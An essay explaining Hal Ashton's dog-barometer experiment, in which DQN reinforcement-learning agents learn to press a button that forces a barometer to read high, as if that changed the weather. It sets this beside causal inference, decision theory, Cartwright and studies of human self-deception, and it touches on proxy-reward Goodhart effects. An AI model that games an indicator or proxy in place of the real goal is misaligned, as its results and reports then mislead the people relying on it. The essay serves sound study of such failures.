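# Reinforcement-learning agents that manipulate an indicator to change what it measures

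## Indicators, hidden states and interventions

A barometer shows air pressure. High pressure tends to bring sunshine and low pressure tends to bring rain, so reading the needle helps a person decide whether to take a coat. Moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather. People know this without thinking about it, but a computer program that learns only from its own experience has to find it out, and sometimes it learns instead that moving the needle does change the weather.

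In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Such an agent may learn to manipulate an indicator as if that changed what the indicator measures. Hal Ashton gives a deliberately simple example in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (2021; first preprint November 2020). A dog in Scotland wants to walk in the sun. It can see a barometer, and it can press a button that forces the barometer to read high. Ashton tried two standard learning algorithms, and one of them produced dogs that pressed the button and then walked out without a coat. Ashton treats this mistake as a causal version of Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

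### One cause with two effects

Air pressure is the *hidden state* in this example, the fact about the world that affects the agent's reward but that the agent cannot observe. The *reading* is what the indicator shows, a noisy effect of the hidden state. *Pressing* is an action that sets the reading directly without changing the hidden state.

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The barometer's graph needs three arrows: from pressure to the reading, from pressure to the weather, and from the press to the reading. No arrow runs from the reading to the weather, or from the press to the pressure or the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains that an arrow from X to Y means that changing X from outside would change Y for at least one setting of the other variables. A missing arrow therefore means that changing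 X from outside would not change Y for any setting of the other variables.

A barometer's reading and the weather are correlated only because both depend on air pressure. Philosophers used the barometer as a stock example long before it appeared in work on learning algorithms. David Papineau (1978) compared the fall of a barometer with the condensation of water vapour, both of which follow a drop in pressure and precede rain. Rain would have come even if the barometer had not fallen, but not without the condensation. Papineau used the comparison to raise a difficulty for accounts that reduce causation to regular patterns among events, since the two cases can show much the same pattern.

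In Ashton's version, the pressure in one period determines that period's reading, with some error, and influences the weather in the next period. The dog meets that later weather if it goes out. A press appears in the reading one period later.

### Seeing a high reading and making one

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes, so the change affects what the variable causes but not what normally causes it. The encyclopedia's example is a gas grill, whose flame normally depends on the gas and the igniter. If someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, the flame no longer depends on either. The meat still cooks because the flame still acts on it, but the setting of the gas knob does not change.

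The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses do(X = x) to denote an intervention that sets X to the value x. On the graph, the operation deletes every arrow pointing into X and leaves the rest. So do(reading = high) deletes the arrow from pressure to reading but keeps the arrow from pressure to weather. Ashton describes the button press as such an intervention and concludes that a barometer whose button has been pressed gives no information about the pressure.

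The same operation has a simple form in probabilities. When nobody touches the barometer, the three variables follow the rule

P(pressure, reading, weather) = P(pressure) × P(reading | pressure) × P(weather | pressure)

where the vertical bar means "given". The intervention fixes the reading, so the middle factor drops out:

P(pressure, weather | do(reading = high)) = P(pressure) × P(weather | pressure)

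Summing over high and low pressure gives P(sun | do(reading = high)) = P(sun), so forcing the reading to be high does not change the chance of sun.

Ashton's tables put numbers on this. In the simplest setting, pressure is high half the time, independently of what it was before. The barometer shows it correctly 90% of the time. Sun follows high pressure 90% of the time and low pressure 10% of the time. The rest is arithmetic from those figures:

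| Situation | Chance that pressure is high | Chance of sun |
|---|---|---|
| Barometer reads high, nobody pressed | 90% | 82% |
| Barometer reads low, nobody pressed | 10% | 18% |
| Barometer reads high after a press | 50% | 50% |
| No barometer in the house | 50% | 50% |

The 82% is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, which weights the chance of sun under high and low pressure by the probability of each pressure given the reading. The 50% after a press is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, because the dog then knows only how often pressure is high in general. A dog that mistakes P(sun | reading high) for P(sun | do(reading = high)) overestimates its chance of sun by 32 percentage points, and it could not detect the error by looking at the dial.

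Moving a barometer's needle counts as an intervention in the strict sense only under certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who looks up the true air pressure and sets the dial to match. The experimenter acts freely, and the dial still predicts the storm, though it has no influence on it. To exclude such cases, the philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock put conditions on an intervention. It alone must fix the variable. It must affect the outcome only through that variable, unlike giving a drug that also helps patients through a placebo effect. It must not be caused by something that affects the outcome independently of the variable, a condition the experimenter fails because the air pressure determines the dial setting and also affects the storm. Finally, it must leave the outcome's other causes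 unchanged.

That experimenter's case involves a *confounder*, a common cause of an action and its apparent result that is hidden from whoever studies the data, here the record of dial settings and storms. *Causal Models* gives a numerical example. Cheryl sometimes has a potassium deficiency that she cannot detect. It makes her likely to eat a banana and likely to get a migraine, but the banana has no effect on the migraine. Her chance of a migraine is about 65% on days when she eats a banana and about 12% on days when she doesn't. If an intervention determines whether she eats one, the chance is 26% either way. Suppose a banana is worth 1 unit to her and a migraine is worth −20. If she goes by the correlation, eating a banana looks much worse than going without, with an expected value of about −12 against −2.4. If she goes by the effects of intervening, she should eat it, at −4.2 against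 −5.2.

In the barometer problem, air pressure is a common cause of the reading and the weather, but the reading is not an action, so pressure is not necessarily a confounder. In the simplest setting, pressure takes a fresh value each period, so the decision to press and the weather that follows have no common cause. A separate tally of walks that followed a press would then give the right answer, 50% sun. Pressure becomes a confounder when it tends to persist. A dog that presses whenever the barometer reads low will then press mostly during spells of low pressure, and rain will follow its presses more often than average, although the presses do not cause it.

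### Rewards, values and what the agent can observe

At each step a reinforcement-learning agent receives an *observation*, chooses an *action* and receives a *reward*. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. The usual aim is to maximise the total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ to the power t, where γ, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1. Ashton sets γ at 0.95, so a reward ten steps away is multiplied by about 0.6. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, point out that this discounted sum equals the expected total reward of an agent whose run has a fixed chance of ending after each step, which is 5% when γ is 0.95.

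The *value* of a state under a policy is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on. The value of an action follows from it:

value of action a in state s = R(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s, a, s′) × V(s′)

Here R is the immediate reward, T is the probability that action a leads from s to the next state s′, V is the value of that next state, and the sum runs over all possible next states. An agent with good estimates of each action's value can simply take the action with the highest value.

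Pressing a button on a barometer brings no reward by itself. In Ashton's setup it may carry a small penalty, equal to the penalty for waiting indoors. Any reason for the agent to press must therefore come from the second term, its estimated value of the next state, in which the barometer reads high.

The formula assumes that the agent knows which state it is in. Kaelbling and colleagues call this kind of problem a Markov decision process, in which the environment is *fully observed* and the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. In a *partially observed* environment, the agent gets only an observation that depends on the state. Their example is a robot in an office building, where corridor junctions look much alike and a corner can be mistaken for a corridor. The barometer problem is also partially observed, because the dog never sees the pressure. Ashton acknowledges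 this in a footnote but treats the problem as fully observed, explaining that people commonly apply the algorithms this way.

Kaelbling and colleagues describe a partially observed problem with two separate functions. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, and the observation function gives the probability of each observation, given the action and the state it led to. Pressing and waiting have the same transition function for the air pressure and differ only in the observation function. After a wait, the barometer reads high with probability 0.9 if the pressure is high and 0.1 if it is low. After a press, it reads high with probability 1 in both cases, so the dog loses its only useful observation for no benefit.

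An agent that tracks its own actions can account for this. It can maintain a *belief state*, a probability for each possible hidden state, and update it after each step using its last action and the new observation. With the numbers above, a high reading after a wait raises the probability of high pressure from 50% to 90%, while a high reading after a press leaves it at 50%. To tell these situations apart, the agent only needs to remember whether its last action was a press.

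A *memoryless policy* chooses the action from the current observation alone. Kaelbling and colleagues call this the naive approach to partial observation, since a robot using it would have to do the same thing at every place that looks the same. The dog has the same problem because "high" looks the same whether the weather or the dog produced it. If the dog follows a memoryless policy and goes out without a coat in one case, it must do so in the other.

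Still, a dog without memory doesn't have to press. The policy "wait while the barometer reads low, go out without a coat when it reads high" needs no memory and works well. A dog that follows it never presses, so every high reading it sees is caused by the weather. A memoryless dog gets into trouble only if its policy includes pressing.

### Relying on a reading and acting on it

Both policies use the barometer. The dog that waits for a high reading *relies on* it as evidence about the pressure. By the arithmetic above, it walks out with an 82% chance of sun. This is sensible, and it requires the reading only to correlate with the weather, not to influence it. Waiting leaves that correlation undisturbed. The dog that presses *acts on* the reading, as though changing it would also change the pressure or the weather. It walks out with a 50% chance of sun, though it gave up as much to press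 as the other dog gave up to wait.

People use forecasts, gauges and medical tests to learn about things they can't observe directly, and an agent that did not use such readings would perform badly in most partially observed environments. But the same correlation supports both relying on an indicator and manipulating it. A learner that has correctly found that high readings precede sunny walks still needs to know whether this holds for readings it produces itself.

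One might expect reinforcement learning to be good at this, because the agent can press the button and check the weather outside instead of inferring the effect of a press from old weather records. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2024), divide causal questions into those about seeing, doing and imagining what would have happened otherwise, and they give reinforcement learning as the typical example of doing. Ashton also remarks that reinforcement learning naturally intervenes in the environment it learns about.

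The dog also has nothing to gain by deceiving itself. Pressing the button would be an obvious way to collect more reward if the reward depended on the dial, but it depends on the coat and the actual weather, so a false "high" brings no reward of its own. Why, then, would an agent learn to press the button when it can test it as often as it likes and its reward comes from the true outcome?

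## The dog barometer experiment

Ashton built the dog's house as a small simulation to find out whether ordinary learning algorithms would make this mistake. He took the barometer from a lecture by Ricardo Silva, a professor at University College London. Each episode, meaning one run of the simulation, starts with the dog indoors and ends when it goes for its walk. In every period the dog chooses one of four actions: it can wait, press the button, leave with a coat or leave without one. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* gives these rewards for the walk:

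| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| With coat | 4 | −8 |
| Without coat | −8 | 8 |

Each period indoors gives a reward of −1, whether the dog waits or presses. If the chance of sun is p, the average reward for leaving is 16p − 8 without a coat and 4 − 12p with one. The coat is therefore better only when the chance of sun is below 3/7, or about 43%. A dog that knows nothing about the pressure faces a 50% chance of sun and should leave the coat at home.

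### What happens in each period

The barometer shows the current pressure correctly 90% of the time. The next period's weather, which the dog will meet if it leaves, follows the actual pressure 90% of the time.

The dog can also see the current weather through a window, but that weather depends on the previous period's pressure. When each period's pressure is independent of the last, seeing the current weather doesn't help the dog predict the weather on the coming walk.

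The agent loses as much by pressing as by waiting, and pressing affects the pressure no more than waiting does, so pressing is like waiting for a period with a broken barometer.

### What each strategy earns

The problem is small enough to solve by hand, so Ashton's results can be checked. In the first case, pressure is high half the time, independently of the past. A high reading that nobody forced means an 82% chance of sun, so leaving without a coat earns 0.82 × 8 − 0.18 × 8 = 5.12 on average. A low reading means an 18% chance of sun, and leaving with a coat earns 0.82 × 4 − 0.18 × 8 = 1.84 on average.

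Three strategies matter here. A dog that *dresses by the barometer* leaves at once, without a coat if the reading is high and with one if it is low. Half the episodes start with each reading, so it earns

½ × 5.12 + ½ × 1.84 = 3.48

A dog that *waits for a high reading* leaves without a coat when the barometer reads high and otherwise stays in for another period. Writing V for its average total reward,

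V = ½ × 5.12 + ½ × (V − 1)

which gives V = 4.12. This dog waits one period on average and pays 1 for it, but it always walks out on a good forecast.

A dog that *presses at a low reading* also leaves without a coat when the barometer reads high. In half the episodes it finds a high reading at the start and does as well as the waiting dog. In the other half it presses, pays 1 and goes out with a 50% chance of sun, which brings 0 on average. Its total is

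½ × 5.12 + ½ × (−1 + 0) = 2.06

These averages ignore the discount factor of 0.95, which the algorithms use in training. Discounting lowers the waiting strategy's average to 3.92 but doesn't change the ranking of the three strategies. The other two averages stay the same because the walk after a press is worth 0.

All of the pressing dog's reward comes from the episodes in which it never presses. The cost of the press is easier to see by comparing what the dog can expect once it has seen a low reading:

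| Choice at a low reading | Average reward from then on |
|---|---|
| Wait until the barometer reads high, then leave without a coat | 3.12 |
| Leave with a coat | 1.84 |
| Press, then leave without a coat | −1.00 |
| Leave without a coat | −5.12 |

The only choice worse than pressing is ignoring the forecast, which is plainly foolish. The dog's mistake in this case is pressing, since going out without a coat afterwards is reasonable. Even if the dog knew its high reading was worthless, it would do better without the coat, averaging 0 rather than −2.

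### The two algorithms

Ashton tested two deep reinforcement-learning algorithms, which use neural networks to store what they learn. One was DQN (deep Q-network), which estimates the value of every action for each observation and picks the action with the highest estimate. It stores past experiences and learns from batches sampled from them. DQN is *off-policy*, meaning it can estimate the value of the best policy while following a different one to explore. It was already well known for learning to play Atari video games.

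A2C, or advantage actor-critic, uses one network output to choose actions and another to estimate how good the current situation is. It is *on-policy*, meaning it is designed to improve the policy it is currently following.

Ashton wanted to see what would happen if someone applied standard tools without thinking about causation, so he took both algorithms from a public software library, Stable Baselines3, and kept its default settings. The networks had two layers of 64 units each. Neither algorithm's observations included the dog's past actions.

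Ashton trained each algorithm on two versions of the task, a baseline in which the dog could see the pressure directly and one in which the pressure was hidden. He trained each combination of algorithm and version 10 separate times, for 100,000 episodes with DQN and 20,000 with A2C. He gave DQN more episodes because it learns less efficiently, and chose both numbers so that training would settle on a strategy. He then evaluated the strategies over 10,000 episodes.

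He ran this whole design twice. In the first experiment pressure was independent between periods. In the second it had a 75% chance of staying the same from one period to the next. The table sets his reported averages beside the ones that follow from the rules of the environment:

| Pressure | Algorithm | Strategy in 10 runs | Reported average | By arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, visible | DQN | 10 waited for high pressure | 5.39 | 5.40 |
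| Independent, visible | A2C | 7 waited for high pressure, 3 dressed by the barometer | 4.80 | 4.82 |
| Independent, hidden | DQN | 10 pressed at a low reading | 2.05 | 2.06 |
| Independent, hidden | A2C | 10 waited for a high reading | 4.15 | 4.12 |
| Persistent, visible | DQN | 10 dressed by the pressure | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| Persistent, visible | A2C | 10 dressed by the pressure | 4.58 | 4.60 |
| Persistent, hidden | DQN | 8 pressed at a low reading, 2 pressed unless the reading was high and the sun was out | 0.87 | 0.82 |
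| Persistent, hidden | A2C | 10 dressed by the barometer, but waited if it read low and the sun was out | 3.58 | 3.69 |

### Results when pressure is independent

When the pressure was hidden, every DQN dog learned to press and every A2C dog learned to wait. The DQN dogs received about half as much reward as the A2C dogs (2.05 against 4.15) after five times as many training episodes. This split is unlikely to be luck, because if both algorithms were equally prone to pressing, the chance that all 10 pressing dogs among the 20 would come from DQN is about 1 in 185,000.

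When DQN could see the pressure, it found the best strategy in all 10 runs and never pressed the button, so it had no general bias toward pressing. The best strategy is to wait for high pressure, which earns an average of 5.40. High pressure means a 90% chance of sun, which makes the walk worth 6.4 on average, and waiting subtracts an average of 1. A2C found this strategy in only 7 runs. DQN therefore did better than A2C when the pressure was visible, but much worse when it was hidden. Ashton suspects that this is because DQN learns from stored experiences that mix genuine high readings with forced ones.

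The three remaining A2C dogs are slightly puzzling. Ashton says they used the barometer to decide whether to wear a coat, even though they could see the pressure itself. If so, the average across the 10 runs would be 4.82, close to the 4.80 he reports. If those three had dressed by the pressure, it would be 5.16. But if the counts are swapped, so that seven dogs dressed by the pressure and three waited, it would be 4.84. We can't tell from the reported average which of these happened.

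The caption to the results contains a clearer error. It says that the optimal strategy A2C recovered when pressure was hidden was dressing by the barometer. The text of the conference paper says it was waiting for a high reading, and the numbers support the text. Waiting earns 4.12 and dressing by the barometer earns 3.48, so A2C's reported 4.15 fits only waiting. The table also lists all 10 runs under waiting. In the preprint, the error appears in both the caption and the text.

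By the same arithmetic, Ashton must have applied the cost of staying in, which he describes as optional, in these runs. Without that cost, waiting would have earned 5.12 and pressing 2.56. His averages must also be undiscounted, since waiting would have earned 3.92 with discounting.

### Results when pressure persists

In the second experiment a low reading is bad news for the next period too. After one, the chance that the current pressure is high is 10%. The chance that the next period's pressure is high is therefore

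0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.30

instead of the 50% in the first experiment. Waiting becomes less attractive as a result. A dog that holds out for a high reading now waits about 1.5 periods on average instead of 1, and if it has had to wait, the high reading that it eventually sees is less trustworthy because it follows a low one. Its average falls from 4.12 to 2.80. Dressing by the barometer still earns 3.48, since that dog never stays in.

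Pressing suffers more. The dog still presses after a low reading, and now a low reading forecasts continued low pressure. The chance of sun on the walk after a press is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34%, so leaving without a coat earns −2.56, and the press itself costs another 1. The average for the whole strategy is

½ × 5.12 + ½ × (−1 − 2.56) = 0.78

This is barely better than leaving without a coat every time, which earns 0 and doesn't require a barometer. The dog now makes a second mistake by not putting on its coat when the chance of sun is only 34%. Leaving with a coat as soon as it saw the low reading would have earned 1.84 instead of −3.56.

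The window is also useful because pressure tends to persist, so sun outside suggests that pressure was high in the previous period and may still be high. Two of the 10 DQN dogs learned to leave without a coat only when the barometer read high and the sun was out, and to press in every other case. Pressing makes the barometer read high, so after the first press such a dog keeps pressing until it sees sun through the window, then leaves without a coat.

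This second pressing strategy earns 0.97. In a third of episodes the reading and the window agree from the start, and the dog leaves immediately with an 86% chance of sun. In the rest it presses about three times on average and then leaves with a 61% chance of sun, much better than the 34% of the simpler pressing strategy, because the window is still informative after the barometer stops being so. The penalty for staying in offsets most of this gain. Ashton also describes the strategy as an improvement but still inefficient.

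All 10 A2C dogs avoided the button again. Ashton reports that they dressed according to the barometer, but waited when it read low while the sun was out. A low reading alone leaves a 10% chance that pressure is high, but sunshine raises that chance to 21%, and wearing a coat in the sun greatly reduces the reward. In that case, waiting for better information earns about 2.07, compared with only 0.82 for leaving with a coat.

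Most of the reported averages are close to the calculated ones. An average over 10,000 episodes has a standard error of roughly 0.06 to 0.08 in this environment, so DQN's 0.87 is consistent with the calculated 0.82. A2C's 3.58 is harder to reconcile with the 3.69 that its reported strategy should earn. The gap is nearly two standard errors if the figure comes from 10,000 episodes in total, and about six if each of the 10 dogs had 10,000 episodes. Ashton doesn't make clear which is the case. The reported figure is about halfway between 3.69 and the 3.48 expected from dressing by the barometer, so perhaps some of the runs learned that simpler strategy. A2C still earned about four times as much as DQN.

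### Limits of the experiment

The experiment shows that a standard algorithm can learn mistaken pressing and keep doing it, even though it can press without limit and its reward comes from the real weather. It doesn't show how common this is, because it uses only one toy environment, with two levels of persistence and one set of rewards. Ten runs with the same settings are little evidence of what would happen with other settings.

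The experiment also can't isolate the cause of A2C's success. DQN and A2C differ in how they explore, what they store, how they update their estimates and how long Ashton trained them, and he didn't vary these one at a time. He calls A2C's success a surprise and says further work should check whether it is consistent or an artefact of this environment.

The dogs also lacked a recurrent network, which carries information from one period to the next. A designer could easily remove this disadvantage. Ashton suggests trying a recurrent network, and says that adding past actions to the observation may solve the problem. But he argues that the dog barometer isn't a straw man, because real problems almost certainly contain hidden variables, and the effects of an action may last so long that adding more history doesn't help.

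No one appears to have published a replication, although Ashton put the code online and the environment is simple enough to make the experiment easy to rerun. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) cites the dog barometer as evidence that reinforcement-learning systems can be susceptible to Goodhart's law, but its own experiments concern a different problem. They give the agent a *proxy reward*, an imperfect stand-in for the reward the designer cares about, and measure whether optimising the proxy harder eventually lowers the true reward. This happened in 19.3% of the experiments, which covered grid worlds, random environments and tree-shaped ones.

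Karwowski and colleagues computed their policies with value iteration, which uses the environment's actual transition probabilities. Their agents therefore had the effects of their actions right but the reward wrong. The 19.3% doesn't measure how often an agent would make the mistake of Ashton's dogs, which had the correct reward but were wrong about what the button did.

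## Why pressing looks rational from observational data

A dog that has watched the barometer for years without touching it can make a simple case for pressing the button. Sun usually follows a high reading, and pressing the button produces a high reading, so sun will usually follow a press.

Both premises are true in Ashton's environment, but the conclusion is false. Sun follows 82% of unforced high readings but only 50% of presses. The same form of argument fails elsewhere. For example, most people lying in hospital beds are ill, but a visitor who lies down on one is probably well. The generalisation is based on people who were admitted as patients.

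### The missing premise

Because a press always makes the barometer read high,

P(sun | press) = P(sun | reading high, press)

The dog's records give it a different quantity, P(sun | reading high). Its argument works only if the two are equal:

P(sun | reading high, press) = P(sun | reading high)

This third premise means that the reading *screens off* the press from the weather. In general, A screens off B from C if someone who already knows A learns nothing more about C from B.

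The premise would be true if the press affected the weather only through the reading. Flipping a light switch, for example, lights a lamp only by closing a circuit so that current flows through it. Someone who knows that current is flowing learns nothing more about the light from hearing who flipped the switch.

On the barometer's graph, by contrast, the press and the pressure both affect the reading, so learning about one cause changes what one can infer from the reading about the other. Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, give the example of a doorbell, whose chime normally means that someone is at the door, but not to a person who has just pressed their own bell. A dog that remembers pressing should likewise discount the high reading as evidence of high pressure.

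The dog can't see the pressure itself. If the pressure were known, neither the dial reading nor whether the button was pressed would help predict the weather.

### What the argument promises

The argument for pressing looks even better once the dog works out the rewards. Suppose the barometer reads low, pressure is independent from one period to the next, and the dog discounts the next period's reward by 0.95. It has learned from untouched readings that leaving without a coat at a high reading earns 5.12 on average. If it assumes that this also holds after a press, it values pressing and then leaving without a coat at

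−1 + 0.95 × 5.12 = 3.86

Waiting costs the same but brings a high reading only half the time. Writing W for the value of waiting until the barometer reads high,

W = −1 + 0.95 × (½ × 5.12 + ½ × W)

which gives W = 2.73. Putting on the coat and leaving at once earns 1.84.

| Choice at a low reading | Value according to the argument | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Press, then leave without a coat | 3.86 | −1.00 |
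| Wait for a high reading, then leave without a coat | 2.73 | 2.73 |
| Leave with a coat | 1.84 | 1.84 |

The dog estimates two of the three values correctly, but its estimate for pressing is wrong and is the highest of the three. Pressing seems to bring, immediately and with certainty, what a waiting dog may get only later, if at all.

The more reliable the barometer, the more this argument overestimates the value of pressing. With a perfect barometer, sun would follow 90% of untouched high readings, and the argument would give pressing a value of 5.08, while the true value would still be −1. If the barometer were right only half the time, a high reading would not help predict the weather, and the argument would give the correct value of −1.

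More records of the same kind don't help either. Imagine a second house where the barometer controls the weather. Its needle reads high half the time at random, and sun follows 82% of high readings and 18% of low ones. As long as nobody presses, the records from the two houses are statistically identical, but in the second house pressing really is worth 3.86 and is the best action at a low reading. A million days of such records would let a dog estimate the 82% very precisely, but not work out which house it lived in.

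By keeping a separate tally of walks after a press, the dog could soon find out whether the chance of sun on those walks is really 82%. If it were, only about one in 900 sets of 20 walks would have ten or fewer sunny ones. With the true chance of 50%, that result is more likely than not.

An agent could press thousands of times and still get the value of pressing wrong if it uses the stored value of "barometer reads high" as its estimate. The estimate would be wrong because the agent doesn't separate walks after a press from walks after an ordinary high reading.

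### Evidential and causal decision theory

Philosophers have long argued over which probabilities should guide a choice. *Evidential decision theory* weights each outcome by its probability given that the agent performs the act, P(outcome | act). *Causal decision theory* weights each outcome by the probability that the act would bring it about, written P(outcome | do(act)) in Pearl's notation.

The pressing dog treats a correlation as an effect, but this mistake doesn't follow from evidential decision theory. That theory conditions on the act, and when pressure is independent of the act, the probability of sun given a press is 50%, the same as under do(press). Evidential and causal decision theory therefore both value pressing at −1. The dog goes wrong by conditioning on the high reading and leaving out its own press, which evidential decision theory requires it to include.

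The two theories part when something that affects the weather also influences the decision to press and the dog doesn't know about it. Here is an invented case. Pressure has a 75% chance of staying the same from one period to the next, and high pressure puts the dog in a playful mood that it doesn't notice. It presses in 80% of high-pressure periods and 20% of low-pressure ones. Given that the dog has pressed, the chance that the next period's pressure is high is

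0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65

and the chance of sun on the walk is 62%. If an outsider forced the dog to press at random times, it would be 50%. Evidential decision theory uses the 62% and so counts the press as good news about the weather. Causal decision theory uses the 50%.

A defender of evidential decision theory can reply that if a dog noticed its mood, it would condition on that too, and the press would then give it no further evidence about the pressure. Philosophers call this the tickle defence. It works only if the agent can detect whatever is influencing it.

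The choices of Ashton's dogs depend only on what they observe and on random exploration. When pressure persists, a dog that presses at every low reading has a 34% chance of sun afterwards. Both theories give this figure after accounting for the low reading, and neither would recommend what the DQN dogs did.

### Cartwright on effective strategies

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (1979) that associations alone can't distinguish strategies that work from those that don't. She was responding partly to Bertrand Russell, who held that science needs only laws of association, which describe how often things occur together.

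Cartwright's main example is a letter from TIAA-CREF, a company that insured college teachers. The company told her that people with its life insurance lived longer on average than customers of ordinary commercial insurers, but admitted that buying a policy wouldn't make her live longer. Owning a policy is like a high reading, since it goes with long life among people who bought it for the usual reasons. Buying one in order to live longer is like pressing the button. Cartwright considers it an objective fact that this strategy doesn't work, whatever anyone believes or wants.

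One could try to define an effective strategy as one that raises the probability of the goal, so that P(goal | strategy) > P(goal). The insurance policy passes that test. Cartwright credits Allan Gibbard and William Harper with the point that such an increase may be spurious, and a spurious correlation is no reason to act. She proposes to hold the other causes of the goal fixed and average over them. A strategy is then effective if

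Σ P(goal | strategy, K) × P(K) > Σ P(goal | K) × P(K)

where K runs over the possible combinations of the goal's other causes. In the barometer problem K is the pressure. The chance of sun is 90% under high pressure and 10% under low pressure, whether or not the dog presses, so both sides come to 50% and pressing fails the test.

The formula contains only ordinary probabilities, but its answer depends on which factors the analyst chooses to include in K. Cartwright gives the example of smoking, which causes heart disease. If smokers exercise much more than other people, they may have less heart disease overall, even though smoking raises the risk among both exercisers and non-exercisers. Leaving exercise out of K would then make smoking look like a good way to prevent heart disease.

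Controlling for too many variables is just as bad as controlling for too few. Cartwright discusses graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall chance of admission than men. The difference disappeared in most of the 85 departments, because women tended to apply to departments that rejected more of their applicants. This is a reasonable defence against a charge of discrimination, since applying to a popular department does cause rejection. If the difference had disappeared only when applicants were sorted by how well they roller-skated, it would not have been a defence, because roller-skating ability doesn't affect admission.

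A dog that included the reading in K would make an error of this kind. Among high readings, sun follows 50% of those that came from a press and 82% of the rest, so pressing would seem to make sun less likely, even though it has no effect on the sun. The table of frequencies doesn't show that pressure should be held fixed rather than the reading, and Cartwright concludes that this choice requires causal laws. She adds that two worlds could share all their laws of association and differ in their causal laws. That is a stronger claim than the example of the two houses supports, since their records would differ as soon as somebody pressed.

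Cartwright considers the objection that she has confused true probabilities with frequencies in limited data. According to this objection, if the analyst has already held every real cause fixed, sorting people by an irrelevant trait such as roller-skating can't change the true probabilities, so any change in the observed frequencies must be a fluke of the sample. She replies that such correlations are often stable over time and across random samples, and can pass any practical statistical test, however strict. Anyone who dismisses them as false needs an account of "true probability" that rules out exactly the right correlations, and she thinks this account would have to serve the same purpose as her causal laws.

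I expect a determined opponent would keep looking for one, but the objection matters little for the barometer. Ashton set the probabilities himself, so the 82% would hold even in an infinite sample. The dog also goes wrong for a different reason than in the roller-skating case. It leaves out a real cause, the pressure, because it can't observe the pressure.

When the strategy is uncorrelated with the goal's other causes, Cartwright's formula reduces to the plain conditional probability, so associations are enough. A dog that presses at random can therefore measure the effect of pressing without observing the air pressure. It still has to know that its presses are unconnected with the other causes of the weather, which is itself causal knowledge.

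### People who try to produce good news

People sometimes manipulate an indicator even when they could work out that this is pointless. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in circulating cold water before and after exercise. Some were told that people with a long life expectancy tolerate the cold better after exercise, and others were told that they tolerate it worse. On the second trial, the students' tolerance shifted in whichever direction they had heard was healthy. Because the two groups heard opposite stories, exercise alone can't explain the result.

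In this experiment, health is the hidden state, tolerance is the reading, and holding out longer on purpose is pressing. It isn't clear how far the students knew they were doing this. Exploring Your Mind, a popular psychology site, reports that 29 of the 38 denied trying to influence the result, and that about 60% of these thought their hearts were healthy. The site gives the number of participants as 34 in one place and 38 in another, so these figures call for some caution.

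In their second experiment, Quattrone and Tversky asked 315 undergraduates whether they would vote in an election. Each student read one of two theories about which kind of voter decides the margin of victory. Only one theory let the students imagine that their voting could induce like-minded people to vote too. Students who read that theory were more likely to say they would vote, although a single vote had the same causal impact under both.

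An evidential decision theorist could defend these voters, since a person's own choice may be evidence of how similar people will choose. The students in the cold water are harder to defend, because someone who knows they held out on purpose should give the result less weight as a sign of health, just as a dog that knows it pressed should ignore the dial.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, describe two opposing views in a long-running dispute about such cases. The first view is that self-deception is just judgement biased by what a person wants to believe. The second is that part of the self actively manipulates information, much as one person deceives another. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, rejects this comparison with deceiving someone else and lists Quattrone and Tversky among those who rely on it.

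*Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer, 2010) gives the account closest to the barometer case. It proposes that people intervene but choose to view their action as an observation, which then supports a flattering diagnosis. The paper predicts that this requires a situation vague enough to allow either description, and tests the prediction in four experiments with a dot-tracking task. A cold-water test is vague in this way because nobody knows exactly how long they would have lasted without trying harder.

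The students' behavior doesn't explain why DQN presses the button, because a button press isn't vague and a reinforcement-learning agent gets no comfort from a high reading. It does show that a learner can intervene on an indicator and then interpret the reading as though it hadn't. In Ashton's dogs, the cause may be the much more mundane fact that the observation doesn't include the last action.

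### Rats that cause a tone themselves

Rats may handle the distinction better. Blaisdell, Sawa and Waldmann (2006), in *Supporting Online Material for Causal Reasoning in Rats*, describe an experiment with almost the same causal graph as the barometer. Over six days, 32 rats learned that a light was sometimes followed by a tone and sometimes by sugar water. They also heard a noise together with sugar water. Each pairing occurred four times a day. For some rats, a clicking sound replaced the light, and the tone and noise swapped roles.

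The researchers then put a lever into the cage for the first time. When one rat pressed it, the tone sounded for ten seconds in its own cage and in that of a partner, whose lever did nothing. The researchers counted how often each rat poked its nose into the feeder to measure whether it expected sugar water. A rat that believed the light caused both the tone and the sugar water should infer from a tone it had not produced that the light had occurred and sugar water was coming, but it should infer neither from a tone it had just produced itself.

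The researchers excluded five rats that had not learned to approach the feeder and lost the data of four others to equipment failure, which left 23. These rats poked less during a tone they had caused than during one they only heard (p < 0.05). Whether they had caused the noise, which had always come together with sugar water, made no difference. The interaction between the two conditions, on which the causal interpretation depends, was only just significant (p = 0.05).

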